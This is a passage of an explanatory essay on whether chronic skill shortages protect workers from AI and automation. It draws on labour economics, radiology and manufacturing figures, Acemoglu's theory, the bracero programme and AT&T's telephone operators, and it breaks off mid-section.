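# Do chronic skill shortages protect workers from automation?

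## What a chronic skill shortage is and what protection from automation would mean

A chronic skill shortage exists when employers are persistently unable to find qualified people at the pay and conditions they offer. Hospitals, software firms and building contractors have complained of shortages on and off for decades. Automation is the use of machines for tasks that people did before, and artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it to drafting, translating, reading scans and writing code. A popular argument holds that where workers are scarce, machines take nobody's job because they do work that nobody was doing. *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández, 2026), a study of German firms, begins by quoting a 2023 Forbes column that makes this argument, saying the latest AI tool was "much less likely to steal someone's job than to help fill roles".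 Economic theory also supports the opposite argument, that employers who cannot find staff have a strong reason to buy machines.

Both arguments lean on the word "shortage", and economists have never been comfortable with it.

### Why posts stay empty

Suppose an occupation pays $30 an hour, and at that wage employers want 1,200 workers but only 800 people are willing to do the job, leaving 400 posts empty. If pay rises to $35, 200 more people are willing to do the job and employers want 200 fewer, so supply and demand meet at 1,000. The raise fills only half of the empty posts, because employers wanted the other half only at the lower wage. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, use supply and demand curves in the same way, and they call the gap an occupational shortage only when the market stays at the lower wage for a sustained period.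 For that to happen, something must be holding back pay or supply.

One explanation for chronic shortages is the "dynamic shortage" that Kenneth Arrow and William Capron described in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), a study of the American market for engineers and scientists. Demand for engineers kept growing, and pay kept lagging behind it. Veneri's *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (1999) summarises the mechanism. A firm needs time to notice that its salary no longer attracts anyone and to approve a higher one, and workers need time to hear of the offer and move. By then demand has grown again.

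Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, had worked out the mathematics for many linked markets, and for a single market it is short. Let *X* be the number of unfilled posts, and let pay rise each year by *kX*, where *k* measures how fast employers react. Let each extra dollar of pay close *s* posts, by drawing in applicants and discouraging openings, and let growing demand open *g* new posts a year. The shortage settles at the size where rising pay closes as many posts as growth opens:

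*X* = *g* / (*k* × *s*)

In the example above, a $1 rise in pay shrinks the shortage by 80 posts. If demand grows by 40 posts a year and employers raise pay by $1 a year for every 100 vacancies, the shortage settles at 50 posts and pay rises by 50 cents a year. If employers raise pay by only 50 cents a year for every 100 vacancies, the shortage settles at 100 posts, but pay still rises by 50 cents a year. Steadily rising pay is therefore a sign of such a shortage, but the speed of the rise does not show how large the shortage is.

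In some occupations, higher pay does little to relieve a shortage for years, because new workers take that long to qualify. Veneri gives the example of American schoolteachers, who generally need a degree, an approved training programme and supervised practice before they get a licence. Training colleges also have a fixed number of places. In other cases, employers cannot raise pay. Many school systems pay all teachers on one scale whatever their subject, and so lose mathematics graduates to private firms. *Hospital Staff Shortage*, a study of nurses in England, starts from the fact that UK hospitals cannot set their own pay rates.

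Long training does not make a shortage permanent, though. Freeman and Salzman (2018) report in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* that after American oil companies raised starting pay for petroleum engineers early this century, the number of graduates began to climb within two or three years. By 2015 it was five times the level of 2005–06. Universities ended up training more engineers than the industry was hiring, just as the oil price fell.

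Other employers could pay more but choose not to. Econlib (2016), an economics site, gives the standard example. A firm employs 100 programmers at $20 an hour and can find no one else at that rate, but one more would come for $21. If the firm pays everybody alike, the newcomer costs it $21 plus a $1 raise for each of the other hundred, or $121 an hour. (Econlib rounds this to $120.) Unless the newcomer's work is worth that much, the firm does better to leave the job unfilled, and it can truthfully report that it cannot find a programmer at the wage it offers. The firm could avoid the raises by offering a signing bonus instead. Veneri adds that employers fear dissension among long-serving staff if newcomers earn more, so existing staff tend to get the raise too, even where no rule requires it.

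In the programmer example, if the work is worth $80 an hour, the firm will not hire at an effective cost of $121 but will still pay $60 for a machine that does the job. By contrast, a licensing rule that keeps unqualified people out of a task may keep machines out as well. Two occupations with equally long lists of vacancies can therefore face quite different prospects of automation, depending on why the vacancies exist. The working paper *How and Why Government, Universities, and Industry Create Domestic Labor Shortages* takes the most sceptical position on causes, arguing that long-term shortages arise only where employers or government agencies interfere with how wages adjust. That is too strong for occupations where training takes most of a decade, but anyone who claims a chronic shortage should still be able to say what keeps it from closing.

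### How to tell whether a shortage exists

The best-known test for a shortage looks at pay. In a 1957 study that Veneri summarises, David Blank and George Stigler considered three definitions. A shortage might mean that there are fewer workers than some social goal requires, such as enough doctors for a given population, or that employers want more workers than they can get at the going wage. They preferred a third definition, that the number of workers grows more slowly than the number employers want at recent salaries. Under that definition, pay in the occupation should rise relative to pay elsewhere. Blank and Stigler also expected employers to give some of the scarce workers' tasks to people with less training and lower wages. They tried the test on engineers, whose supply was causing much public alarm. According to Kuehn and Salzman, the economists who examined that market in the 1950s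 and 1960s found little sign of a classic shortage in wages, employment or graduate numbers.

Relative pay fails as a test for a shortage when the market doesn't set wages. Veneri gives the example of the American nursing shortage of the late 1980s, which almost everyone accepted as real. Between 1984 and 1988, demand for hospital nurses grew fast while their real earnings stayed flat. Hospitals eventually raised wages, used more overtime and recruited harder, and by 1992 the complaints of a shortage had stopped. A test based on pay alone would have detected the shortage only as it was ending.

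Adding more indicators is of limited help. Veneri looked for occupations in which, between 1992 and 1997, employment grew at least 50% faster than average, pay grew at least 30% faster, and unemployment was at least 30% below average. Seven of 68 occupations met all three criteria, but Veneri found no reports of a shortage in six of them, including airline pilots and purchasing agents. Computer occupations, which drew the loudest complaints of shortage that decade, did not meet the criteria. Employment of systems analysts and scientists rose 77%, but their pay rose 13.3%, compared with 13.0% for all workers. Programmers' pay rose 22.6%, but their employment grew only a little faster than average. The unemployment rate is also misleading, because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a programmer who loses a job as a cashier counts as an unemployed cashier.

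Vacancies look like more direct evidence of a shortage. Barnow and colleagues regard a rise in their number and duration as the best indication available, but list several difficulties. A healthy market always has some vacancies, and no agreed line separates a tight market from a shortage. The United States has no vacancy data for most occupations, and official categories group together programmers whose skills employers treat as quite distinct. The time taken to fill a post also depends on how choosy the employer is. Researchers at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, found that job advertisements often list more skills where a few employers dominate a local labour market. A post can therefore stay open for months because the employer has added requirements.

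Carioli and colleagues use a broader measure, from a survey of firms in Germany. It counts posts that a firm could not fill, filled late, or filled with people who lacked the required skills. About 37% of the 2,973 firms reported at least one such post for 2017. The measure captures employers' difficulties well, but it does not distinguish a lack of people from a lack of skills.

Official bodies have not solved these problems. In *Temporary Shortage List* (2026), the Migration Advisory Committee, which independently advises the UK government on immigration, explains how it judged which mid-skilled occupations should keep access to foreign recruitment. Data on pay, vacancies and hours worked rarely gave conclusive evidence of a shortage, so the committee relied mostly on written plans from government departments. It called the departments' evidence generally weak, and it gave borderline cases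 the benefit of the doubt. Only seven occupations failed the shortage test. An occupation's place on an official shortage list is therefore modest evidence that it has a shortage, and weaker evidence that the shortage is chronic.

The committee's figures also show how much of any shortage can be due to the business cycle. The UK had one vacancy per unemployed person at the 2022 peak and 0.4 in early 2026. Barnow and colleagues studied pharmacists, physical therapists, home care workers and special education teachers during the deep American recession that began in 2007. They found no shortage in any of the four occupations at the time, though employers had complained of shortages in all or most of them before. Shortages like these give workers little protection in a recession.

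### Headcount gaps and skills gaps

The largest numbers in public debate come from surveys. A headcount gap is the number of people said to be missing from a field, and it often rests on what managers think they need, whether or not they have money to hire. *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* (Ross, 2025) collects published figures of 2.8 to 4.8 million for cybersecurity alone. By contrast, Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel's study of skilled workers in Chicago and St. Louis in the 1960s counted only positions "for which there were budgeted funds". Need without money does not draw people into an occupation. *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003) argues that young people train as scientists when employers bid up salaries, but not merely because a commission declares that the nation needs more physicists. By the same reasoning,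 a survey gap is weak evidence of how many people employers would keep on once a machine could do part of the work.

A skills gap is a lack of particular abilities among people already employed or applying. An employer can have one even when every job is filled or many people apply. Ross describes such a gap in cybersecurity, where managers struggle to find people with about five years' experience, while beginners outnumber the openings for beginners. Training existing staff can close a skills gap without hiring. In a survey for the *Labour Market Outlook* of the CIPD, the British professional body for personnel managers, 47% of employers with hard-to-fill vacancies had trained existing staff, and 43% had raised wages. A machine that supplies the missing ability can also close a skills gap, which may make less experienced people employable or leave them with nothing to offer that the machine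 lacks.

### Automation, augmentation and tasks

An occupation is a set of tasks, and machines take over individual tasks. O*NET, the US government's occupational database, lists about 19,000 tasks across about 950 occupations. Few occupations consist entirely of work that AI can do, and the Migration Advisory Committee expects that in most, some tasks will change and others will remain.

An occupation can grow even if one of its tasks is automated, and it can shrink under augmentation, in which a machine raises what a person produces while the person still does the job. In an office where ten people each process 100 insurance claims a year, a tool that raises each person's output to 125 replaces nobody at any task, but eight people can now process the same 1,000 claims. All ten keep their jobs only if 250 more claims arrive or were already waiting.

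There is some evidence that jobs can be lost even where AI could augment workers. Loaiza and Rigobon, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grouped O*NET tasks into 750 clusters and scored each for its risk of automation and its potential for augmentation. They then compared the scores with changes in American employment from 2016 to 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings*, high scores on either measure were associated with job losses. For augmentation, the researchers attributed the losses to firms producing more without hiring. The finding is a correlation, and most of those years came before ChatGPT, so it cannot show that AI caused the losses. It still undermines the common assumption that augmentation protects workers.

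### Four things a shortage might protect

Whether workers are protected depends on what they stand to lose, and four outcomes can come apart.

Protection from automation is usually measured by the number of jobs, and then by pay. A tool that lets less qualified people do expert work can leave employment steady while lowering experts' wages, because more people can do the job. Carioli and colleagues cite the economist David Autor's hopeful view that AI could help workers with mid-level qualifications take on complex tasks. The same change would end the scarcity of the specialists who do those tasks now.

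Employers can hire fewer newcomers while everyone already employed does well. They stop advertising junior posts and seldom need to dismiss anyone. Total employment then hardly changes at first, so a study based only on totals will not detect the drop in hiring.

Automation can change what workers do even when their jobs and pay stay the same. A specialist who used to produce something may instead spend the day checking a machine's output. Not everyone will welcome this change, and it alters which skills specialists practise and which skills their successors will need.

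Showing that a shortage protects jobs from automation also requires a comparison. Jobs in a short-staffed occupation may survive for reasons that would have preserved them even without the shortage, such as a law requiring a qualified person's signature or growing customer demand. A fair test would compare the occupation with a similar one that faces the same technology but has plenty of workers.

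There are three views on how that comparison would turn out. The first is that shortages protect workers, because machines first do the work that nobody was available to do. The second is that shortages encourage automation, because employers stand to gain the most from machines where workers are hardest to find. The third is that shortages matter less than how much more customers buy as the work gets cheaper and which tasks still need a person.

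## The case that shortages protect workers

Ageing populations give this view its broadest support. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), David Autor writes that the United States, like the rest of the rich world, "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs". Everyone who will turn thirty in 2053 is already alive, so only immigration can enlarge that generation. Autor said in a speech that Japan, Korea, Greece and Poland could lose up to 40% of their 20- to 64-year-olds within 35 years, a gap that AI could help fill, according to the business news site PYMNTS in *Will AI Eventually Replace Human Workers or Augment Them?* (2025).

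In *Automation v Procreation*, Hal Varian (2019), then Google's chief economist, compared two rough ten-year forecasts for the United States. In one, robots reduce employers' demand for workers, which lowers the share of people in work by 1.76%. In the other, ageing reduces the supply of workers, which lowers the share by 2.7%. Because the ageing effect is 53% larger, Varian expected employers to compete for staff and wages to rise. The comparison depends on the robot forecast, which dates from 2015 and concerns industrial robots. Software that drafts and translates text and writes code could easily make automation's effect the larger one.

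Historical evidence gives the argument more support. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compares countries' birth rates in 1950 with their growth from 1970 to 2020. A birth rate lower by one birth per 100 people was associated with 26.8% higher output per working-age adult. Across local labour markets in the United States, lower birth rates were also associated with faster wage growth. Workers therefore did well on average where they were scarce, but the paper attributes the gains to labour-saving technology, which firms developed and adopted as young workers became scarce. Demand for a particular kind of worker can therefore disappear even when workers are scarce overall.

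Autor accepts this. Farming employed about 35% of American workers in 1900 and around 1% in 2022, although Americans did not eat less. In an interview for *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, a podcast episode from Issues in Science and Technology, Autor repeated that "we're running out of workers" but named translation and medical transcription as occupations under serious threat. People who lose such work can find other jobs, but probably not ones that pay as well. A shortage can protect an occupation only if that occupation itself has unfilled work.

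### How unmet work absorbs extra output

Professional bodies and employers make the argument about particular occupations. Stephen Harden, president of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, said in the College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains* (2026) that "AI does not mean we need fewer doctors", and pointed to a shortage of 2,300 radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. Brittany Ng, a vice president at Siemens, an industrial technology company that sells AI software, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Ms. Brittany Ng* (2026) that manufacturers had more than 400,000 open jobs. In the spoken version, which Siemens published, she said the problem was "not AI coming for industrial jobs" but a shortage of skilled workers.

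The argument is that a shortage leaves a backlog of work that buyers want at current prices but nobody is available to do. When a tool raises each worker's output, the extra output goes toward clearing the backlog, and no one is surplus until it is gone. Employers who remember how long the last vacancy took to fill will also hesitate to dismiss anyone. Workers who could easily find another job can insist on a say in which tools they use and how.

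The size of the backlog determines how much protection it gives. Suppose a field has 70 workers and needs 100, and each worker handles 100 cases a year. Buyers want 10,000 cases and get 7,000. To handle all 10,000, each of the 70 workers would have to complete about 143 cases, or 43% more than now. In general, if a field has *W* workers and lacks *G*, and demand stays fixed, output per worker can rise by this much before anyone is surplus:

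*G* / *W* = 30 / 70 ≈ 43%

Beyond that point, the shortage no longer protects workers. If output per worker rises by 60%, 63 people can do all the work and seven of the 70 are surplus. If it doubles, 50 people are enough.

Many studies of AI measure time saved rather than extra output. A tool that cuts the time for a job by 30% lets a worker do 1/0.7 times as much, or about 43% more. So if a field needs 100 workers and has 70, a 30% saving of time closes the gap. Autor cites an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time that professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. That would more than close the gap if the whole job consisted of such tasks. If they took up half the working day, the saving would be 20% of the day, and the field would still need ten more workers.

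According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), productivity gains from AI usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments. A field that lacks 30 of every 100 workers it needs could absorb the whole workplace range. A field that lacks 10 of every 100 could absorb a gain of only 11%, which is below the bottom of that range. These studies tested older tools than the ones now on sale, so a shortage large enough to absorb the gains they measured may not absorb those from newer tools.

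The same calculation gives very different results for radiologists and factory workers. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, puts the UK's shortfall at 2,313 full-time posts, compared with 4,396 consultants and 466 locums (temporary doctors). American manufacturing employs about 12.5 million people.

| Field | Workers | Missing | Rise in output per worker that closes the gap | Equivalent saving of time |
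|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70 | 30 | 43% | 30% |
| UK radiologists, 2025 | 4,862 | 2,313 | 48% | 32% |
| UK radiologists, College forecast for 2030 | 60 of every 100 needed | 40 of every 100 needed | 67% | 40% |
| US manufacturing | about 12.5 million | 400,000 | 3% | 3% |

Radiologists are better protected than the table suggests, because they spend only about 48% of their time reporting on scans. If AI sped up nothing else, it would have to cut reporting time by two-thirds to save 32% of their working week. So far its effect has been far smaller. Over half of UK departments use AI to help interpret images, and nearly three-quarters of those told the College that AI had no effect on their workload.

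In manufacturing, the vacancies give almost no protection. Ng's testimony also credits industrial AI with productivity improvements of up to 40%. If the whole sector achieved that and sold no more than it does now, about 9.2 million people could do the work of the present workforce and of the 400,000 vacant jobs, and 3.3 million current workers would no longer be needed. Factories may well sell more, but then growing sales, not the shortage, would protect the jobs. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, objects to the same testimony, arguing that companies present AI both as a remedy for scarce labour and as a way to need less of it. Rohde grants that one sector can be short of workers while 7.6 million Americans are unemployed, as they were in February 2026, but warns that firms can use a real shortage in one place to justify cuts elsewhere.

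### When the gap is inflated

The calculation also depends on *G* counting only people employers would pay to hire. If managers in the 70-worker field say they need 30 more people but have money for only ten, the margin is 10/70, or 14%. A tool that raised output by 25% would then make some workers surplus, even though managers still reported a large shortage in surveys.

The College's figure has some of this weakness because it is an estimate of how many more radiologists safe and effective care would require, not a count of vacancies. Hospitals froze recruitment in 38% of radiology departments in 2025, twice the share of the year before, while the estimated shortfall grew. If hospitals funded only half of the missing posts, the margin would fall from 48% to 24%.

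Hospitals do, however, pay to fill part of the gap. UK hospitals spent £362 million in 2025 on outside reporting firms, extra paid sessions and short-term locums. The College estimates that this would have paid the salaries of more than 3,000 consultants. The spending is good evidence that hospitals will pay to have scans read, and also evidence that someone is already reading many of them. If AI let hospital radiologists read more scans, hospitals could save money by sending less work to outside firms. The radiologists those firms employ would lose work first, which would protect hospital staff for longer.

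### The reply that demand also grows

Holders of this view answer that the backlog keeps growing as the tools improve. Autor describes demand for health care, education and computer code as almost limitless. In radiology, the College reports that the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 5.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, while the number of consultants grew by 3.9% a year. It therefore expects the shortfall to reach 40% of the required workforce by 2030.

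At those rates, the work wanted per radiologist grows by about 1.9% a year. NHS England's target for productivity growth is also 1.9% a year, so meeting it would only keep the shortage from getting worse. Faster gains would use up the 48% margin. If AI raised output per radiologist by 5% a year, the margin would last about 13 years, compared with eight if demand and staffing stayed fixed. At 10% a year, it would last about five years instead of four. Growing demand is therefore a strong reply only if tools improve slowly.

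Some of the growth may also be avoidable. Between 2016/17 and 2023/24, emergency departments doubled the number of CT scans they ordered, although attendances per head stayed about the same. The College complains that doctors order too many scans that do not help patients, and it wants the health service to cut them, which would shrink the backlog that protects its members. The reply so far concerns growth from causes such as ageing and new medical guidelines. Buyers may also want more because AI makes the work cheaper, but that effect does not depend on a shortage.

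### Keeping people who are hard to replace

Even when a tool leaves some staff with too little to do, an employer may keep them to avoid the cost of hiring again, a practice economists call labour hoarding. Suppose a technician costs $8,000 a month, and finding and training a replacement costs $60,000. Keeping an idle technician is cheaper than dismissing one if the employer expects to need them again within seven and a half months. The harder a replacement is to find, the longer it pays to wait, so a shortage protects workers through a temporary drop in work, but not if the employer expects the tool to do their work permanently.

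Tools can also help employers keep staff by making the work less exhausting. The best evidence comes from Japanese nursing homes, which struggle to find and keep carers. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) used differences in robot subsidies between places to study the robots' effects. Subsidies give homes a reason to buy robots that has little to do with their own staffing, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the robots from the circumstances of the homes that choose them. Homes that adopted robots had less difficulty keeping staff and employed more carers and nurses on flexible contracts. In an earlier study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that carers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, and that homes with robots used fewer physical restraints and had fewer patients with pressure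 sores.

This case is about as favourable to the argument as any could be. The homes were short-staffed, the number of old people was rising, and the robots helped with lifting and monitoring but could not run a ward. The extra jobs were also mainly on flexible contracts, which are easier to end. The studies did not compare nursing homes with a similar service that had plenty of workers, so they cannot show how much the shortage itself contributed.

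In other jobs, the tool that keeps people from quitting may also make them easier to replace. Autor cites a study of customer service agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in which agents with an AI assistant were about 14% more productive and new agents were less likely to quit. With the assistant, newcomers reached the level of experienced agents in three months instead of ten. Faster training makes workers cheaper to replace, so employers have less reason to keep staff who have too little to do.

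Employers can also shrink an occupation without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who retire. About 21% of UK consultant radiologists are likely to retire within five years. If hospitals replaced none of them, the number of consultant radiologist jobs would fall by about a fifth.

### Bargaining over how tools are used

Scarce workers can bargain for higher pay. In May, 1,470 of 7,469 American radiology job advertisements had been open for more than 60 days, and radiologists' average pay had risen 9% in a year to $571,000 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). These workers could also bargain over technology, for example by refusing a system that leaves them to approve a machine's reports at speed. The College wants radiologists to lead the use of AI in their departments and hospitals to reject tools whose value is unproven.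 Its members can back up such demands by leaving. More than three-quarters of the consultants who left the health service in 2025 were under 60, and some of them went abroad or into private practice.

There is much less evidence that scarcity gives them this kind of influence. In the census, one clinical director complained that managers make decisions about imaging without consulting radiologists and expect them to absorb the extra work. A radiologist who leaves over this gets a better job, but the managers still choose the tools for those who stay.

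Employers and governments can also respond to a scarce profession by giving its work to others. Autor describes how, in the early 1960s, a group of American nurses and doctors responded to a growing shortage of primary care physicians by creating a new occupation, the nurse practitioner. These nurses have extra training and can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians could do before. The shortage had given physicians more bargaining power, but it had also given others a reason to find substitutes for them. The American Medical Association, the physicians' main lobby, fought the change hard, with limited success. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor hopes AI will similarly let workers in other fields take on expert work, and so lower the price of medical care, legal advice and education.

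## The case that shortages invite automation

In the 1960s another kind of worker substituted for scarce physicians, but machines can also substitute for scarce workers. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that technology had advanced faster in the nineteenth-century United States than in Britain because American workers were scarce and expensive, which gave manufacturers there more to gain from mechanising.

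Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010) collects similar claims about other places. Robert Allen attributes the rapid spread of the spinning jenny in eighteenth-century Britain to high wages, since employers in France and India, where labour was cheaper, adopted it much more slowly. According to Mark Elvin, Chinese spinners abandoned a sophisticated fourteenth-century wheel for spinning hemp, and never used it for cotton, largely because labour was cheap.

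A shortage can also discourage new technology by reducing the number of workers who would use it. Suppose a toolmaker is designing a drill that lets each carpenter do $1,000 more work a year. The drill is worth up to $10 million a year with 10,000 carpenters, and half that with 5,000. High wages also leave builders with less profit to spend on it. In most standard models of economic growth, scarce labour slows technology down in this way.

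### Which technologies scarcity encourages

Acemoglu proved that labour scarcity encourages technological advance if technology is strongly labour-saving and discourages it if technology is strongly labour-complementary. Technology is strongly labour-saving if making it more advanced lowers the marginal product of labour, which is the output that one more worker adds. It is strongly labour-complementary if making it more advanced raises that marginal product.

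In Acemoglu's main version, one firm develops the technology and sells it to all the others. Its best choice is the *θ* that maximises *F*(*L*, *θ*) − *C*(*θ*), where *C* is the cost of development. At that point the last bit of technology adds exactly as much output as it costs. Differentiating this condition shows how the choice of technology responds to the number of workers:

d*θ*/d*L* = (∂²*F*/∂*L*∂*θ*) / (*C*″ − ∂²*F*/∂*θ*²)

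The denominator is positive because each further advance costs more and adds less, so the sign depends on the numerator. The numerator is the effect of better technology on the value of an extra worker, which equals the effect of an extra worker on the value of better technology because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Therefore, if better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, having fewer workers makes better technology more valuable.

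One of Acemoglu's examples puts numbers on this. Here *θ* measures how far technology has shifted work from people to machines. Output is 3[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)∛*L*], and the technology costs 3*θ*²/2. The best choice is then *θ* = 1 − ∛*L*, and the wage is (1 − *θ*)/(∛*L*)². Acemoglu starts from *L* = 1/64, which can stand for a workforce of 1,000, and uses the example to study a minimum wage. The same equations show what happens if 488 of the 1,000 workers leave:

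| | Workers | Technology (*θ*) | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| 488 workers leave, technology stays the same | 512 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| 488 workers leave, technology adjusts | 512 | 0.80 | 5.00 |

The remaining workers' pay rises by 56% with the old technology, but by only 25% once technology adjusts. Scarcity still helps them, but less than half as much. If the wage rises for some other reason, adjusting the technology reduces employment. If a law set the wage at 5, employers using the old technology would keep 716 of the 1,000 workers, but only 512 after adjusting it.

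It is harder to say how often technology is labour-saving in this strict sense. Growth models usually treat better technology as multiplying output, so that everyone produces, for example, 10% more, and technology of that kind is always complementary. Models in which machines take over particular tasks tend towards the labour-saving case. Wages have risen along with technology for generations, which Acemoglu regards as a reason to think that technology has mostly been complementary. But earlier advances can have raised wages even if the next machine lowers the value of an extra worker. Acemoglu thinks Habakkuk may have been right about the nineteenth century even if scarcity no longer has the same effect in industrial economies. The theorem does not establish whether shortages in general encourage automation, and the answer can differ between two tools used in the same occupation.

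### One task, a person and a machine

Suppose a person does a task for $20 and a machine does it equally well for $24, so employers use people. If workers then become scarce and the cost of a person rises to $26, the machine saves $2 per task. Once the machine is on sale, nobody can charge more than $24 for the task for long, however scarce workers become. Acemoglu applies this comparison to a whole economy, building on a model by Joseph Zeira. Employers use machines for each task where wages are high enough relative to the cost of capital, so they automate more tasks when wages rise.

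In many chronic shortages, however, pay does not rise, for example because hospitals cannot set their own pay rates. A machine may still be worth buying, because an empty post can cost an employer more than the wage. If a task brings in $60 and the wage for it is $20, an employer who cannot find a worker loses $40. A machine that does the task for $24 costs more than the worker would, but it still leaves the employer $36.

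A machine bought to cover vacancies can also threaten existing workers' jobs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a year, and the machine costs $15,000 a year to own plus $9 per task to run. If the firm is fully staffed, it pays its workers $20,000 a year and has no reason to spend $24,000 on having the machine do all the tasks. Now suppose it cannot find staff for 400 of the tasks. Those tasks would bring in $24,000, and the machine can do them for $18,600, so the firm buys it. Once the firm owns the machine, each of the other 600 tasks costs $9 by machine and $20 by hand, which gives the firm a reason to replace the staff it has.

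The machine may also outlast the shortage. When workers become available again at $20, the firm still compares that with the machine's running cost of $9, because it cannot recover the purchase price. The original comparison, $24 against $20, returns only when the machine wears out, and by then a new one may be cheaper. Employers do sometimes go back to people, as the fate of the Chinese spinning wheel suggests, but they need a reason to switch.

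This argument relies largely on the machine doing the whole task as well as a person and having spare capacity. A robot that lifts patients has little spare capacity while it is in use, whereas software can often handle the extra work immediately.

### Farms without braceros

American farms provided something close to an experiment. From 1942 the United States admitted Mexican workers, known as braceros, for seasonal farm work. At the programme's height in the 1950s almost half a million came each year, typically on contracts of six weeks to six months. To raise the pay and employment of American farm workers, the government made braceros more expensive to hire in 1962 and ended the programme in December 1964. The economics seemed so plain that one sociologist told Congress prolonging the programme was like "repealing the law of gravity".

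Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether the policy raised pay. They used government archives to find the number of braceros in each state, then compared states that lost many with states that lost few or none. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than 20% of seasonal farm workers in 1955. By the late 1950s, they made up about a third of the seasonal workforce in the average state of this group. If scarcity raised pay, wages should have risen faster in those six states after 1964 than elsewhere.

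Between 1964 and 1969, real farm wages grew by roughly 14% both in the states that lost many braceros and in those that lost a few, but by about 21% in the states that had never had any. These figures come from *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Employment of American seasonal workers did not rise faster in the states that lost braceros either. Clemens and colleagues calculate that wages in a typical high-bracero state would have risen by about 12% if farmers had kept their methods and equipment, and by about 3% if they had bought more equipment but kept the same methods. The data are inconsistent with both figures. Illegal migration does not seem to explain the result, since border arrests barely rose in the next few years and Mexican records show that almost all the braceros went home.

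Farmers had instead found ways to use fewer workers. Tomato harvesting employed more braceros than any other activity. Machines that roughly doubled each worker's harvest had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers used them. When the programme ended, California growers adopted them rapidly, while growers in Ohio, which the change hardly affected, did not. A simplified example shows why wages need not rise when workers leave. Suppose 100 fields each need ten pickers, or five with a harvester, and both methods cost about the same per tonne. If 300 of the 1,000 pickers leave, growers can switch 60 fields to harvesters and need 300 fewer pickers. The remaining 700 are then enough, and no grower has to outbid another for them.

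Growers had no comparable machine for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers, and output of these crops in the exposed states fell sharply for years. The work that the braceros had done was unmet work in the sense used earlier, but much of it disappeared as growers planned smaller crops or put the land to other uses. When employers can avoid paying more by giving up an activity, workers gain less from scarcity, even where no machine can replace them.

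The evidence on wages and jobs is stronger than the evidence on machines. The tomato comparison covers two states, and the sugar beet figures include only one year after the programme ended. Machines harvested 8% of the upland cotton crop in 1950 and 78% by 1964, so most of the shift to machines came while braceros were still available. Clemens and colleagues say their results support mechanisation and changes in crops as explanations but do not rule out others.

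Patent data provide separate evidence. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, searched the text of American patents from 1948 to 1985 for harvesting and mowing technology and assigned each to one of 16 crops. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labour in 1964 ranged from 2% in tobacco to 55% in lettuce. After the programme ended, each additional percentage point in a crop's foreign share was associated with about 3.3% more patents for that crop. The average crop had previously had about four such patents a year, and a crop with a foreign share one standard deviation (16 points) higher gained nearly three more a year. Before 1965, patenting trends did not differ between crops with higher and lower foreign shares.

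Inventors responded within a few years, which suggests that some of the machines were almost ready and needed only a market. But the extra patenting lasted at least 15 years, too long for a backlog of finished ideas to explain. Patents rose most for harvesting, which took about half of all labour on these crops. They rose less for cultivating and not at all for working the soil. We would expect this pattern if scarcity encourages labour-saving inventions in particular.

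Patented inventions do not always become machines that farmers use. Lettuce, the most exposed of San's crops, was among those whose output fell for years. The inventions also did not make up for the lost workers. San found that farmland in the more exposed counties lost value relative to other land and did not recover. Farmers had bought machines because cheaper labor was no longer available, like the employer who pays $24 for a task that used to cost $20.

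The bracero programme ended suddenly, whereas many of today's shortages build up slowly as populations age. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, described earlier, suggests that slow scarcity also encourages labour-saving technology. But the Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more carers, as we would expect if the robots complement carers. If lifting robots do, Acemoglu's theorem implies that a shortage of carers would by itself have slowed adoption of the robots, and that public subsidies had to overcome this.

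### The telephone operators

Telephone operators became scarce because their employer was growing so fast, not because a law removed them, as happened with farm workers. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and was the country's largest employer by 1920. More than half of its staff were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. An undertaker in Kansas City had invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978.

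Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company records to find out why AT&T automated its telephone service. Managers said that manual service was becoming too complex, qualified operators were hard to find, and operators' wages were rising. One warning in 1930 was that if the company kept growing at the same rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. The company caused part of this shortage by hiring almost only young, white, American-born women.

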